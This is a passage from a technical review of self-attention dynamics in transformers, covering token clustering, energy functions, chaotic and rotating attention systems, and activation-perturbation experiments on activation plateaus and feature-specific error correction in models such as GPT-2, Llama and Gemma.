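These clusters are metastable states. Rigollet points out that they are more useful than the final state, because a network that maintains several clusters can represent more than a network that collapses everything to a point. The important quantity for a real network is therefore how long the clusters survive compared with its depth.

Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, estimated this lifetime. They used discrete steps, as many dimensions as tokens ($N$ of each), and tokens that do not attend to themselves. Let $\Delta$ be one minus the largest overlap between two different clusters, on a scale where identical directions have an overlap of 1. The lifetime of small clusters then grows roughly as

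$$\frac{1}{\gamma N}\, e^{\beta \sqrt{N}\,\Delta}$$

where $\gamma$ is the size of each step. For 1,024 tokens, a gap of 0.86, $\beta = 1$ and their step size of 0.3, this comes to billions of steps. Simulations with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens followed the predicted scaling.

Gao and colleagues call these states attractors, which is correct for an infinitely large system. In a finite one, tokens always pay a little attention to other clusters, so the clusters eventually drift together. This drift would be too slow to notice in a network with a hundred layers, although such a network might also have too few layers to form the clusters. In the simulations, random starting vectors formed small clusters only when $\beta$ exceeded a threshold. Below it, the tokens converged to nearly the same vector. Just above it, one very large cluster coexisted with many small ones, and at higher values only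 small clusters remained.

### Clustering in real networks

Rigollet shows some evidence of clustering in ALBERT, a language model that uses the same weights at every layer. As the tokens pass through the layers, more and more pairs come to point in nearly the same direction. ALBERT is a favorable case because the theory requires every layer to apply the same step. GPT-2 has different weights at each layer, and Farid found no clear drift toward agreement among the tokens in the trained model.

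The placement of normalization also affects how fast tokens cluster. If a network normalizes each token after adding the attention output, the remaining difference between token directions in a symmetric version of the model shrinks like $e^{-2t}$. GPT and Llama models instead normalize before attention, which lets the token vectors grow longer. The same update turns a longer vector less, so the difference shrinks only like $1/t^2$, and doubling the depth reduces it by a factor of four. Clustering may therefore occur in these models but be too slow to matter much.

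The theory does help to explain why several long-context systems, including Qwen, scale attention with the logarithm of the text's length. In a long text, attention can otherwise spread so thinly that every token receives nearly the same average. Rigollet considers $n$ tokens that all have the same overlap $\rho$ with each other, and sets $\beta = \gamma \log n$, where $\gamma$ is now an adjustable constant. If $\gamma$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, the outputs of a single attention layer converge to the same direction as $n$ grows. Above that value, each token attends mostly to itself, and the overlap does not change. For an overlap of 0.5, the boundary is at $\gamma = 2$, and one layer at exactly that value raises the overlap to 0.8.

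### The symmetry condition

The identity matrices are a strong assumption, but other weights also give an energy function. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, by J. D. Mireles James, states a sufficient condition. On the unit sphere, with weights that do not change between layers, it is

$$Q^\top K = V = V^\top$$

The energy is then the one above with $x_i^\top V x_j$ in place of $x_i \cdot x_j$.

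The condition comes from matching attention's update to the downhill direction of this energy. The energy falls fastest when token $i$ moves along a sum of the vectors $Vx_j$ with weights proportional to $e^{\beta\, x_i^\top V x_j}$. Attention moves the token along a sum of the same vectors but computes the weights from $Q^\top K$, so the two directions agree if $Q^\top K = V$. This matrix must also be symmetric because the energy terms for each pair of tokens contribute to the downhill direction of both, just as the influences in Hopfield's network had to be equal in both directions. The softmax denominators differ between tokens, but they only change how fast each token moves, so the energy still never rises.

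Ordinary training does not push the weights toward this condition. In the smallest GPT-2, whose token vectors have 768 entries, the two matrices would have to match in all 589,824 entries and also be symmetric. Almost any small change to the weights would break such an equality. Researchers studying wrong answers in Qwen models have measured a related symmetry, that of the Jacobian.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a layer that fails it may still have an energy function. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, relax it in two ways. For a single head, the query-key product can be asymmetric if its antisymmetric part vanishes on every combination of the starting tokens and the value matrix equals its symmetric part. They also give an energy for several heads if the heads work in mutually orthogonal parts of the space. Both results still apply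 to continuous time and special weights.

### Tokens that rotate forever

A system with an energy function of this kind cannot cycle, so a motion that returns to its starting point rules one out. Mireles James constructs such a cycle with three tokens in a plane and the value matrix

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -2.3 \\ 2.3 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $V$ are $0.2 \pm 2.3i$, which have the general form $a \pm i\kappa$ with $\kappa$ positive. If all three tokens point in the same direction $x$, their weighted average is $Vx$ whatever the attention weights are, so the queries and keys have no effect. For this matrix, the part of $Vx$ perpendicular to $x$ always has length 2.3. The tokens therefore turn together at 2.3 radians per unit of time and complete a circle in $2\pi/\kappa$, or about 2.73 units.

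Each turn multiplies small differences between the tokens by $e^{-2\pi a/\kappa}$. In the example, this factor is 0.58, so the tokens come back together after a small disturbance. The rotation is an attractor whenever $a$ is positive, for any queries, keys and temperature, but a search for fixed points would miss it because it is a cycle. If $a$ is negative, the differences grow and the tokens leave the shared orbit.

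Matrices that aren't constrained to be symmetric often have complex eigenvalues, but this does not imply that rotation is common in deep networks. With more than two dimensions, tokens that agree follow the direction that the value matrix amplifies fastest, so the rotation lasts only if a complex pair has the largest real part. The rotation must also be fast enough to appear within the available layers, and real layers do not all share the same value matrix.

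### From rotation to chaos

Changing the 0.2 in the matrix to −0.05 makes the shared rotation unstable. Depending on $\beta$, the three tokens can then settle into a different cycle, move without ever quite repeating, or apparently behave chaotically.

The evidence for chaos comes from Lyapunov exponents, which are the long-run average rates at which a tiny difference between two states grows or shrinks. A system has one exponent for each dimension of its state. If the largest is 0.13, a typical small difference grows by a factor of $e^{0.13}$ per unit of time, so it doubles about every 5.3 units. If all exponents are negative, nearby states converge. At $\beta = 1.25$, the three-token system had exponents of about 0.11, 0 and −0.31.

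Mireles James then combined 20 such groups into a system of 60 tokens. One attention head connected tokens within a group, and another, a tenth as strong, connected different groups. Of the 40 largest exponents, 26 exceeded 0.01. Twenty separate groups would have had only 20 such exponents, so the connections seem to have added directions in which small differences grow. Two runs from different starting states gave the same count.

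The result depends on details of the architecture. In a smaller test with six tokens, one way of connecting two chaotic groups kept the chaos, while another apparently turned it into an attracting cycle. The experiments show that attention with constant weights can be chaotic, but the matrices were chosen for their interesting behavior, and Mireles James leaves open whether anything similar occurs in trained transformers.

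### Stable clusters in causal attention

An attention system can have fixed-point attractors even when the symmetry condition fails. The clearest examples come from causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so influence runs only from earlier tokens to later ones.

The first token attends only to itself, so the value matrix alone determines its path. If the largest eigenvalue of that matrix is real and occurs only once, the token normally converges to the corresponding eigenvector or its opposite. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet conjectured in 2024 that, for value matrices with distinct positive eigenvalues, every later token would end at one of the same two points. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (Yi, 2026) disproves this with a counterexample that can be checked in a few lines.

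Let $V$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 8 and 3. The first token settles at $(1, 0)$. Put the second at $(-0.8, 0.6)$ and choose the queries and keys so that it gives weight 1/3 to the first token and 2/3 to itself. The attention output is then

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(8, 0) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-6.4, 1.8) = (-1.6, 1.2)$$

This is twice the second token's vector. It has no component perpendicular to that vector, so the token stays where it is, well away from both $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$.

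The position is stable because how much the second token attends to itself depends on its direction. The first token pulls it toward $(1, 0)$, while its own value vector pushes it toward $(-1, 0)$. If the token moves closer to $(-1, 0)$, it attends less to itself, and the first token pulls it back. If it moves the other way, it attends more to itself, and its own value vector pushes it back. In continuous time, a fixed point attracts nearby states if all the eigenvalues of the Jacobian have negative real parts, and here they are −5 and about −1.76.

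The basin is large, and in a simulation with 20,000 random starting arrangements, 38% ended at an off-axis position of this kind. The fixed point remains an attractor when separate normalized steps of any size replace the continuous motion, which is closer to how real layers work. Yi also constructs a stable arrangement of three tokens whose directions are all at least 90 degrees apart.

Not every choice of weights permits such clusters. Suppose the query-key product is diagonal with entries $a$ and $b$, and $a$ is not negative. Yi proves that two tokens in a plane can have an off-axis attractor for some value matrix with distinct positive eigenvalues exactly when

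$$b - a > \frac{1 + a}{2}$$

If the largest eigenvalue of the value matrix is repeated, a trapped token can escape along the extra direction. If the other eigenvalues also meet a certain condition, every resting state except full agreement becomes unstable. Trained weights are unlikely to have an exact repeat, so the stable clusters are probably the more relevant case.

This result fits the memory view better than the original clustering theorem does, because causal attention can keep tokens apart permanently and the outcome depends on where they started. But the examples have constant weights and no feed-forward layers.

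### What the feed-forward layers add

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, put the feed-forward layer back into the particle model. It adds a push that depends only on the token's own direction:

$$\dot{x}_i = P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_j p_{ij} V x_j + \Phi(x_i)\Big)$$

They then checked how much this term matters in GPT-2, Pythia, Mistral and Llama models. At each layer, they compared the direction in which attention alone would turn a token with the direction it actually turned. One minus the cosine of the angle between the two directions was 0.41 in GPT-2 and 0.63 in Llama-3-8B, where 0 would mean perfect agreement. Attention alone therefore poorly predicts how tokens move in these models.

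Another experiment split the feed-forward output into a part parallel to the token's vector, which changes its length, and a perpendicular part, which changes its direction. Keeping only the perpendicular part raised the prediction loss by 0.07 to 1.72, depending on the model. Keeping only the parallel part raised it by 7.19 to 12.96, about as much as removing the feed-forward layers altogether. The feed-forward layers therefore help mostly by changing the vector's direction, but the 1.72 increase shows that the change in length also matters in at least one model. In many layers, attention made the token directions more alike and the feed-forward layer spread them out again.

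To look for attractors, Mudarisov and colleagues searched for directions that a layer would leave almost unchanged. They treated each layer as if it were applied repeatedly to a single token and reduced attention to its value matrix. The search covered two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, and the Jacobian showed how small differences around each candidate would develop:

| Part of the layer | Candidates | Attracting | Mixed | Repelling |
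|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 100 | 15 | 73 | 12 |
| Feed-forward only | 140 | 8 | 118 | 14 |
| Both | 140 | 8 | 116 | 16 |

"Mixed" means that small differences shrink in some directions and grow in others, as they do at a saddle point. Of the 140 candidates for complete layers, only 8 looked like attractors. The candidates were only approximate fixed points, because the search allowed a sideways push of up to 5% of the total. Within a rough approximation, this counts against the idea that individual layers have many valleys. Disturbing the activations of a trained model tests the idea more directly.

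The same study used a dynamical view of layer order to develop a method for speeding up transformers, without relying on an energy function or attractor basins. In most transformers, the feed-forward layer can't start until attention finishes. Mudarisov and colleagues measured how much the feed-forward layer's output would change if it took its input from before attention, and ran the two in parallel where the change was small. In GPT-2-large, doing this in 18 layers gave an estimated speedup of 1.24 times and raised the loss by only 0.02. Doing it in just four of the most sensitive layers raised the loss by 0.29.

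### Jacobians in place of an energy

The Jacobian is available whether or not an energy exists. Tomihari and Karakida used it to study looped attention models, which apply one layer repeatedly and so have a well-defined repeated step. Their basic model adds the original input $C$ back at every loop:

$$X_{t+1} = \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(X_t + \eta\,(C + \mathrm{Attn}(X_t))\big)$$

The state $X_t$ contains all the token vectors, and $\eta$ is the step size. RMSNorm rescales each token vector to a fixed length, then multiplies its $j$-th entry by a learned number $\gamma_j$.

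Normalization turns out to do much of the work of keeping the loop stable. The Jacobian of one complete loop can stretch a small difference by at most

$$\frac{\max_j |\gamma_j|}{R}\,\big(1 + \eta\,\|J\|\big)$$

where $R$ is a lower limit on the length of each token's vector just before normalization, and $\|J\|$ is the largest factor by which attention alone can stretch a difference. The longer the vectors are before rescaling, the smaller this bound becomes.

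Normalization also keeps rotation from lengthening the vector. A discrete step along the tangent of a circle lands outside the circle. With step size $\eta$ and angular speed $\omega$, each step multiplies the vector's length by $\sqrt{1 + \eta^2\omega^2}$. For $\eta\omega = 0.5$, this factor is 1.12, and after 16 loops the vector is about six times as long. Dividing by the length at each step removes this growth and lets the rotation continue.

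Tomihari and Karakida tested the models mainly on Sudoku puzzles, with 16 loops during training and more at test time. The accurate models had Lyapunov exponents close to zero. Their largest exponent was typically slightly positive, at about 0.1, so small differences in their states tended to grow slowly. Models with the symmetric weights that guarantee an energy function had negative exponents, as expected for a system that settles down, but solved fewer puzzles. Exponents were similar on an image dataset and a language modeling task.

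This is a correlation, but the researchers also intervened during training. Accuracy fell when they added a penalty that pushed the product of the value and output matrices toward symmetry, and it rose when they used a penalty that kept the largest singular value of each weight matrix near one. The energy-based version also required orthogonal matrices, so symmetry may not explain the whole drop. Even so, the comparison favors controlling the Jacobian over imposing an energy.

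One energy-like quantity did prove useful for monitoring. It comes from AKOrN, a looped model by Miyato and colleagues that divides each token into small rotating units. With $Y_t = C + \mathrm{Attn}(X_t)$ for the total push on the tokens, the pseudo-energy is

$$E_{\text{pseudo}}(t) = -\sum_i x_i(t) \cdot y_i(t)$$

The pseudo-energy is low when the tokens already point in the direction the model pushes them. Miyato and colleagues found that it mostly falls as the model runs and that predictions with lower pseudo-energy tend to be better. Tomihari and Karakida call it a pseudo-energy because no theorem guarantees that it decreases when the model uses self-attention.

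They offer an explanation without valleys. If attention acts approximately like multiplication by its Jacobian, repeated loops gradually align the state with the directions that this matrix amplifies most. In the Sudoku model, the top 2% of these directions came to account for nearly 40% of the state. The falling pseudo-energy mainly reflects this alignment. The pseudo-energy can still help rank answers, but it should be compared with simpler signals, such as the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. The models in these experiments lacked causal masking and feed-forward layers, which ordinary language models have.

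### Models built to have an energy

Another option is to start from an energy function and derive the layer from it. The Energy Transformer (Hoover et al., 2023) repeatedly applies one block, which updates the tokens to lower a single energy for the whole input. Its natural task is to fill in missing parts of an image from the visible parts, which is close to the original sense of associative memory.

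The design does not carry over to ordinary text generation. Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025) explain in *NRGPT* that a single energy for the whole text lets later tokens influence earlier ones, and that simply blocking this influence breaks the guarantee. Their model, NRGPT, instead gives each token its own energy, which depends only on that token and the ones before it. This energy has a log-sum-exp attention term and a feed-forward term.

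The guarantee is weaker here because a token's energy may rise while earlier tokens are still changing its landscape. The first token depends on no others, so with suitable step sizes its energy falls until the token settles. The second token's energy can then only fall, and the same holds for each later token once all the tokens before it have settled. In a test on nested arithmetic problems with 64 tokens and 30 steps, the energies fluctuated and then levelled off, as the theory predicts.

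This is direct evidence that a looped transformer converges to resting states. Measuring the size of their basins would also require disturbing the tokens and checking whether they return. Looping alone does not guarantee convergence, because the most accurate Sudoku models also applied one layer repeatedly and had slightly positive exponents.

An energy restricts the weights in several ways. The block must be the same at every step, the matrices that produce the attention output must be tied to the ones that compute the scores, and the two feed-forward matrices must be related. Dehmamy and colleagues compared NRGPT with an ordinary GPT and with a recurrent GPT, which reuses one layer but has no energy. The table gives the loss on held-out web text, where lower is better:

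| Model | Token vectors of 768 entries | About 125 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT | 2.92 | 2.93 |
| Recurrent GPT | 3.45 | 3.08 |
| NRGPT | 3.47 | 3.30 |

When the models use vectors of the same size, reusing one layer causes almost all of the drop in performance. But the two recurrent models then have only 85 to 90 million parameters, compared with 124 million for the ordinary GPT. When all three have a similar number of parameters, reusing the layer raises the loss by 0.15 and the energy-based design adds another 0.22. The total gap of 0.37 means that NRGPT assigns the correct next token about 31% less probability, on a geometric average, than the ordinary model. NRGPT also requires up to twice as much computation per step as the recurrent GPT and is more sensitive to training settings. The step sizes that guarantee falling energy do not necessarily produce the best models.

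A milder approach gives each layer its own energies instead of using a single energy for the whole stack. In *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (Xu, Couturier and colleagues, 2026), passing through a layer takes one downhill step on each of that layer's energies. For attention, this requires the key matrix to equal the value matrix, and the query matrix to equal the output matrix. For the feed-forward part, the same matrix must expand the vector and shrink it again. Weights can differ between layers, and the context stays fixed while a token takes its step.

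Xu and colleagues report that these layers can match Llama-style baselines at a scale of hundreds of millions of parameters, so using them can reduce performance by close to nothing. But the energy provides a much weaker guarantee, since no single quantity falls from the first layer to the last. The attention energy also lacks the quadratic term of the modern Hopfield network, so it has no lowest point, and repeated steps would push the token outward without normalization. A downhill step on this energy therefore does not move the token toward a stored pattern.

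These energies have so far been more useful for designing transformers than for interpreting them. Xu and colleagues use theirs to decide which matrices to share and whether to take extra steps within a layer. Dehmamy and colleagues suggest searching the landscape for alternative answers, stopping early on easy problems, or adding terms that raise the energy of undesirable outputs, but they leave these ideas to future work. Early stopping is difficult because a token's energy is a reliable signal only after the earlier tokens have settled, and waiting for them would give up the parallel processing that makes transformers fast. The pseudo-energy is closer to an interpretability tool because it relates to whether an answer is right, though it comes without a guarantee.

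Energy-Based Transformers, which Gladstone and colleagues introduced in 2025, have a similar name but use the energy differently. The transformer takes the context and a candidate prediction and returns an energy, a number that is lower when the two fit together better. The model then repeatedly revises the candidate to lower the energy, so the state moving through the landscape is the candidate prediction. The activations inside the transformer still pass through an ordinary stack of layers and need not descend any energy. A valley in this landscape corresponds to a prediction that the model scores as compatible with the context, and finding one does not reveal how the layers computed that score.

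## What happens when activations are disturbed

The direct way to test for an attractor is to move the state and see whether it comes back. Researchers can do this in a trained language model by overwriting an activation mid-run and letting the remaining layers continue from the new value. In the experiments below, the state is the residual stream, usually that of the last token, and the repeated step is the move from one layer to the next. Trained models absorb surprisingly large disturbances, but it is less clear that the state returns to where it would have been.

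### Following one token through the layers

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and token vectors of 4,096 entries. They used the last token of each of 1,000 short passages and took two snapshots per layer, one before attention and one before the feed-forward layer. Successive snapshots pointed in increasingly similar directions with depth, but the distance between them also increased, most steeply in the last third of the model. Both can happen because the vectors get longer, and a step of a given size turns a longer vector less. The growing similarity in direction resembles a state settling down, but a state approaching a fixed point should take successively smaller steps.

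They then tested for an attractor by "teleporting" the state. They found the two directions along which the snapshots varied most and laid a grid of points, typically ten by ten, over the plane they span. For each point, they built an activation with that point's coordinates in the plane and average values in all other directions. They put this activation into the model at a chosen layer and followed it through the next 12 half-layers.

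Activations inserted at layers 7, 15 and 23 came back fairly close to the normal path. Those inserted at layer 0 often ended far from it, and those at layer 31 behaved even more erratically. The abstract places the attractor-like behavior in the lower layers, but in these results it is strongest in the middle of the model.

The teleporting test is weak evidence for an attractor. Teleporting erases nearly everything specific to the text, and the test checks only whether two coordinates recover. The normal path came from a single sentence. Fernando and Guitchounts doubt that such drastic changes show how the model responds to subtle ones. They suggest adding noise or swapping in activations from other texts.

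### How growing vectors can imitate convergence

The growth of the vectors can also make two runs appear to converge when they don't. Suppose two runs have reached the states $(10, 5)$ and $(10, -5)$, and the next few layers add $(90, 0)$ to both. The states are now $(100, 5)$ and $(100, -5)$, which are still exactly 10 apart. But the cosine of the angle between them has risen from 0.6 to 0.995, and on a plot scaled to fit the longer vectors, the two paths seem to merge.

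The difference shrinks for later layers as well as in the plot, because each layer normalizes the growing residual stream before reading it. But this growth dilutes all differences equally, including those the model needs to tell one text from another. A Hopfield network instead removes errors and keeps the differences between its stored patterns. An experiment can distinguish dilution from error correction by comparing how the same disturbance affects real and artificial activations.

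A second study, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, replaced the two-dimensional view with exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. The product of the Jacobians of successive layers describes what becomes of a tiny disturbance by the end of the stack. Its singular values $\sigma_i$ are the factors by which it stretches different directions. The study summarizes them as an effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which a disturbance still matters:

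$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

For the complete stack, the effective rank was 6.7 in Llama, 5.9 in Gemma and about 42 in OLMo, although these models have thousands of dimensions. OLMo's developers publish its training checkpoints, so the study could also measure the model before training. Its effective rank was about 326 at that point, so training accounts for much of this funneling.

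However, funneling does not imply convergence. A map that stretches one direction 100-fold and leaves a second unchanged has an effective rank of about 1.001 but shrinks nothing. In Llama's middle layers, 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues had a magnitude above one, so some disturbances can grow there. The calculation also treats each token as the only one in its context, which removes the influence of the surrounding text.

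The same study casts doubt on the idea that layers move activations downhill on an energy landscape, since such layers would have symmetric Jacobians. On a scale where a symmetric matrix scores 1, the scores for Llama's layers rose from about 0.04 near the start to 0.70 near the end. Nearly all of this rise came from the part of each layer that passes its input on unchanged. Without that part, the score stayed below about 0.20 at every depth.

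### The plateau experiment

Jacobians describe only tiny disturbances. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tried much larger ones in the smallest GPT-2. Their experiment has five steps:

1. Run the model on a text of ten tokens and record the last token's activation $a$ after the first layer.
2. Choose a direction $d$, for example toward the activation from another text, and rotate $a$ toward it by an angle $\theta$ without changing its length.
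3. Put the rotated activation back into the model and run the remaining layers.
4. Measure how far the predictions have moved from those of the undisturbed run.
5. Repeat with larger angles.

If $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ perpendicular to $a$, the rotated activation is

$$a(\theta) = \cos\theta \; a + \sin\theta \; \|a\| \, \frac{d_\perp}{\|d_\perp\|}$$

The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k p_k \ln (p_k / q_k)$, where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities of token $k$ before and after the disturbance. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. If the model was originally certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.5 means this token's probability has fallen to 61%.

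In GPT-2, the divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, and then it rose. A 40-degree rotation is a large disturbance, since it moves the activation by 68% of its length. Heimersheim and Mendel call the flat stretch an activation plateau. When they started from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions began to change immediately. Growing vectors alone are unlikely to explain this difference, because both kinds of activation passed through the same layers.

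In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues extended the experiment to OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They moved the activation in a straight line from its value for one text to its value for another and measured the change in the last layer's activations. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as the last word instead of "very", the last layer's activations stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then were nearly constant again. They call the set of activations on one side of such a jump a stable region.

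The same pattern appeared in the median over 1,000 pairs of unrelated texts. Jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training, while in untrained models the output changed almost evenly along the line. This is further evidence that the regions are learned. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. The exception may depend on the model version or the method, since plateaus appeared in Gemma-2-9B in a later experiment that rotated activations.

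The regions are much larger than the pieces of activation space defined by each combination of on and off units in a feed-forward layer. Along a line between the activations of two texts, hundreds or thousands of these units in Qwen2's last layer switched, but the output typically jumped only once.

### Where plateaus come from

Experiments on GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, show that each layer flattens the plateaus a little more and sharpens the boundary between them. The number of layers between the disturbance and the measurement matters most, although early layers contribute more than late ones.

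The plateaus come mostly from the feed-forward layers. They disappear when these layers are frozen, meaning that each layer's output is replaced with the same average at every point along the line between two texts. Freezing attention in the same way hardly changes the curves. Normalization isn't essential, since a version of GPT-2 Large without it has nearly the same plateaus. The Jacobians of the feed-forward layers are largest near the boundary, so these layers separate activations most strongly there.

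A simple example shows how small effects can accumulate. Let $x$ be the position between two texts, with 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and suppose every layer applies

$$f(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$$

Here, 0 and 1 are attractors, and 0.5 is the boundary between their basins. One layer moves a point from 0.4 only to 0.352, but six layers move it to about 0.002. A point that starts at 0.6 is at about 0.998 after six layers.

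If transformer layers really worked like this, a plateau would be a basin of attraction. But the positions measured in GPT-2 Large are relative. For an activation $x$ and the two undisturbed activations $A$ and $B$ at the same layer, the measure is

$$\frac{\|x - A\|}{\|x - A\| + \|x - B\|}$$

Suppose $x$ is 4 away from $A$ and 6 away from $B$ at an early layer, then 8 away from $A$ and 92 away from $B$ at a late layer. The measure falls from 0.4 to 0.08, even though the distance from $A$ has doubled. The layers may be pushing the two texts' activations apart instead of pulling the disturbed activation back.

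### Does the state return?

A plateau, where later output hardly depends on the disturbance, is not enough to show an attractor, which requires the state itself to return. The layers could produce a plateau because their computations don't depend on the disturbed direction, and the disturbance would then still be present after the last layer. The output step could also mask a remaining difference, but this does not seem to be the main cause. When researchers disturbed GPT-2's twelfth layer instead of its second, a difference in sensitivity between directions disappeared, so the layers in between must contribute.

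| Experiment | What it measured | Shows a plateau? | Shows a return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleporting in Llama | Two coordinates over the next 12 half-layers | Not tested | Weakly, from the middle layers |
| Products of Jacobians | Tiny disturbances at the end of the stack | Not tested | No, since some disturbances can grow |
| Rotation in GPT-2 | Predictions and late activations | Yes | Indirectly |
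| Lines between texts in OLMo and Qwen2 | Activations after the last layer | Yes | Indirectly |
| Layer-by-layer tests in GPT-2 Large | Distance to one text relative to another | Yes | Only in relative terms |

Measurements of late activations come closest to showing that a disturbed run returns toward the undisturbed one. The two runs end much closer together when the disturbance stays inside a plateau than when it crosses the boundary. This supports the limited claim that some disturbances fade relative to real differences between texts within the available layers. A stronger test would track the distance between the two runs at every layer and divide it by the typical distance between unrelated texts at that layer.

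Less evidence supports the idea that each stable region has a single fixed point. Janiak and colleagues also moved activations between those of two sentences, one ending in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud of dust". The output changed steadily from one to the other, and they infer that both sentences lie in the same stable region. If that region were a basin with one fixed point, both sentences would end at that point and the output would not change steadily between them. A stable region may therefore preserve small differences in meaning, which is useful for prediction but unlike recalling one stored pattern.

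In *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions*, Thornhill (2026) looked for attractors at the moment of decision in brain recordings and in five language models working out multi-step answers. The method separates changes driven by input from changes that a system generates through its own feedback. In the cortex, internally generated activity dominated and became stronger when an animal committed to a perceptual decision. The language models were mainly driven by input, showed no such attractor, and committed to an answer only at the output layer.

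This preprint has not been peer reviewed. Part of the contrast follows from the architecture. In a control experiment, the measure separated networks with feedback from equally accurate networks without it. A transformer has no feedback within a single pass, so a brain-like attractor there would be surprising. The study does not rule out plateaus, which need only a stack of layers, and it does not test for attractors across a long conversation.

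### Error correction and the problem of baselines

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because a theory predicted them. Many interpretability researchers assume that a model represents each feature, such as the language of a text or the tense of a verb, as a direction in activation space. They also assume that the model has more features than dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so each active feature produces weak false signals along many others. To compute reliably, the model has to suppress weak signals and keep strong ones. In the error-correction explanation, this suppression produces the plateaus.

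It also predicts that a disturbance's effect depends on its direction. A disturbance of length 10 spread evenly over 100 perpendicular features changes each by 1, while one of the same length along a single feature changes that feature by 10. If changes below 2 have no effect on the model, only the second disturbance affects it.

Heimersheim and Mendel used directions toward other real activations as a rough substitute for features. As predicted, these broke the plateau sooner than directions toward artificial activations. But *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found a flaw in the comparison. Moving from $a$ toward $b$ in a straight line gives $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha b$. At $\alpha = 0.3$, this removes 30% of the original activation as well as adding 30% of the new one, and the removal has its own effect.

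Lee and Heimersheim therefore used the difference between two unrelated activations as the direction, so that it didn't depend on the original activation. They tested this at layer 6 of GPT-2 on about two million tokens, and the advantage of real over artificial directions almost disappeared. Heimersheim has since added a note to the 2024 report expressing less confidence in the result about directions. The correction doesn't affect the plateaus, which also appeared in the new experiments.

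The effect of a random disturbance also depends on how its direction is chosen. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and GPT-2 is less sensitive to random directions that ignore this. This matters when judging the errors of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to break an activation into a short list of features. When researchers rebuilt an activation from such a list, the small error changed GPT-2's predictions far more than a random disturbance of the same size that ignored how activations vary. When the random disturbance accounted for that variation, the two effects were about equal at layer 6, although the comparison varied between layers.

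### The superellipse test

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether a model is more sensitive to two candidate features than to mixtures of the two. This is a more specific test than comparing features with random directions.

Most of the candidate directions came from matched sentences. The gender direction, for example, was the difference between the average activations for sentences like "He ran home" and those for sentences like "She ran home". Each of these contrastive directions used at least 30 pairs of sentences. In total, there were 33 directions, covering 14 concepts, ten natural languages and nine programming languages, and 318 pairs of directions overlapped little enough to use.

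The main experiments rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured the change at layer 40, because plateaus are clearer when more layers lie in between. For each direction, the researchers found the smallest angle at which this change exceeded a threshold. Call these angles $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ for the two pure directions. They then mixed the directions in different proportions, set by an angle $\varphi$, and measured the breaking angle $\alpha$ for each mixture. The results fit the equation

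$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha \cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha \sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

The equation describes a superellipse, which is an ordinary ellipse when $p = 2$ and bulges toward a rectangle as $p$ grows. The exponent $p$ measures how much harder it is to break the plateau with a mixture than with a pure direction.

Suppose each pure direction breaks the plateau at 30 degrees. For an equal mixture, the breaking angle is then:

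- 30 degrees if $p = 2$;
- 31.5 degrees if $p = 2.3$;
- 34.1 degrees if $p = 3$;
- 45 degrees if $p$ is infinitely large, so that each direction has its own independent threshold.

With an exponent of 2, once the two directions are scaled to equal sensitivity, every mixture of them is as effective as the originals, because $\cos^2\varphi + \sin^2\varphi$ is always one. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the whole response for $p = 2$ depends on a single matrix with at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues, so it cannot favor more than $d$ feature directions over all their mixtures, which error correction in superposition would require. Exponents above 2 remove this limit by giving more weight to a disturbance concentrated on one feature. The steeper energy functions of dense associative memories work in a similar way.

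The table gives the exponents for Gemma-2-9B:

| Type of direction | Mean exponent | 95% interval for the mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO, chosen to change later layers as much as possible | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
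| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The strictest control uses differences between random texts. These come from real activations in the same way as the contrastive directions, but the paired texts do not share a concept. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated contrastive directions toward random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

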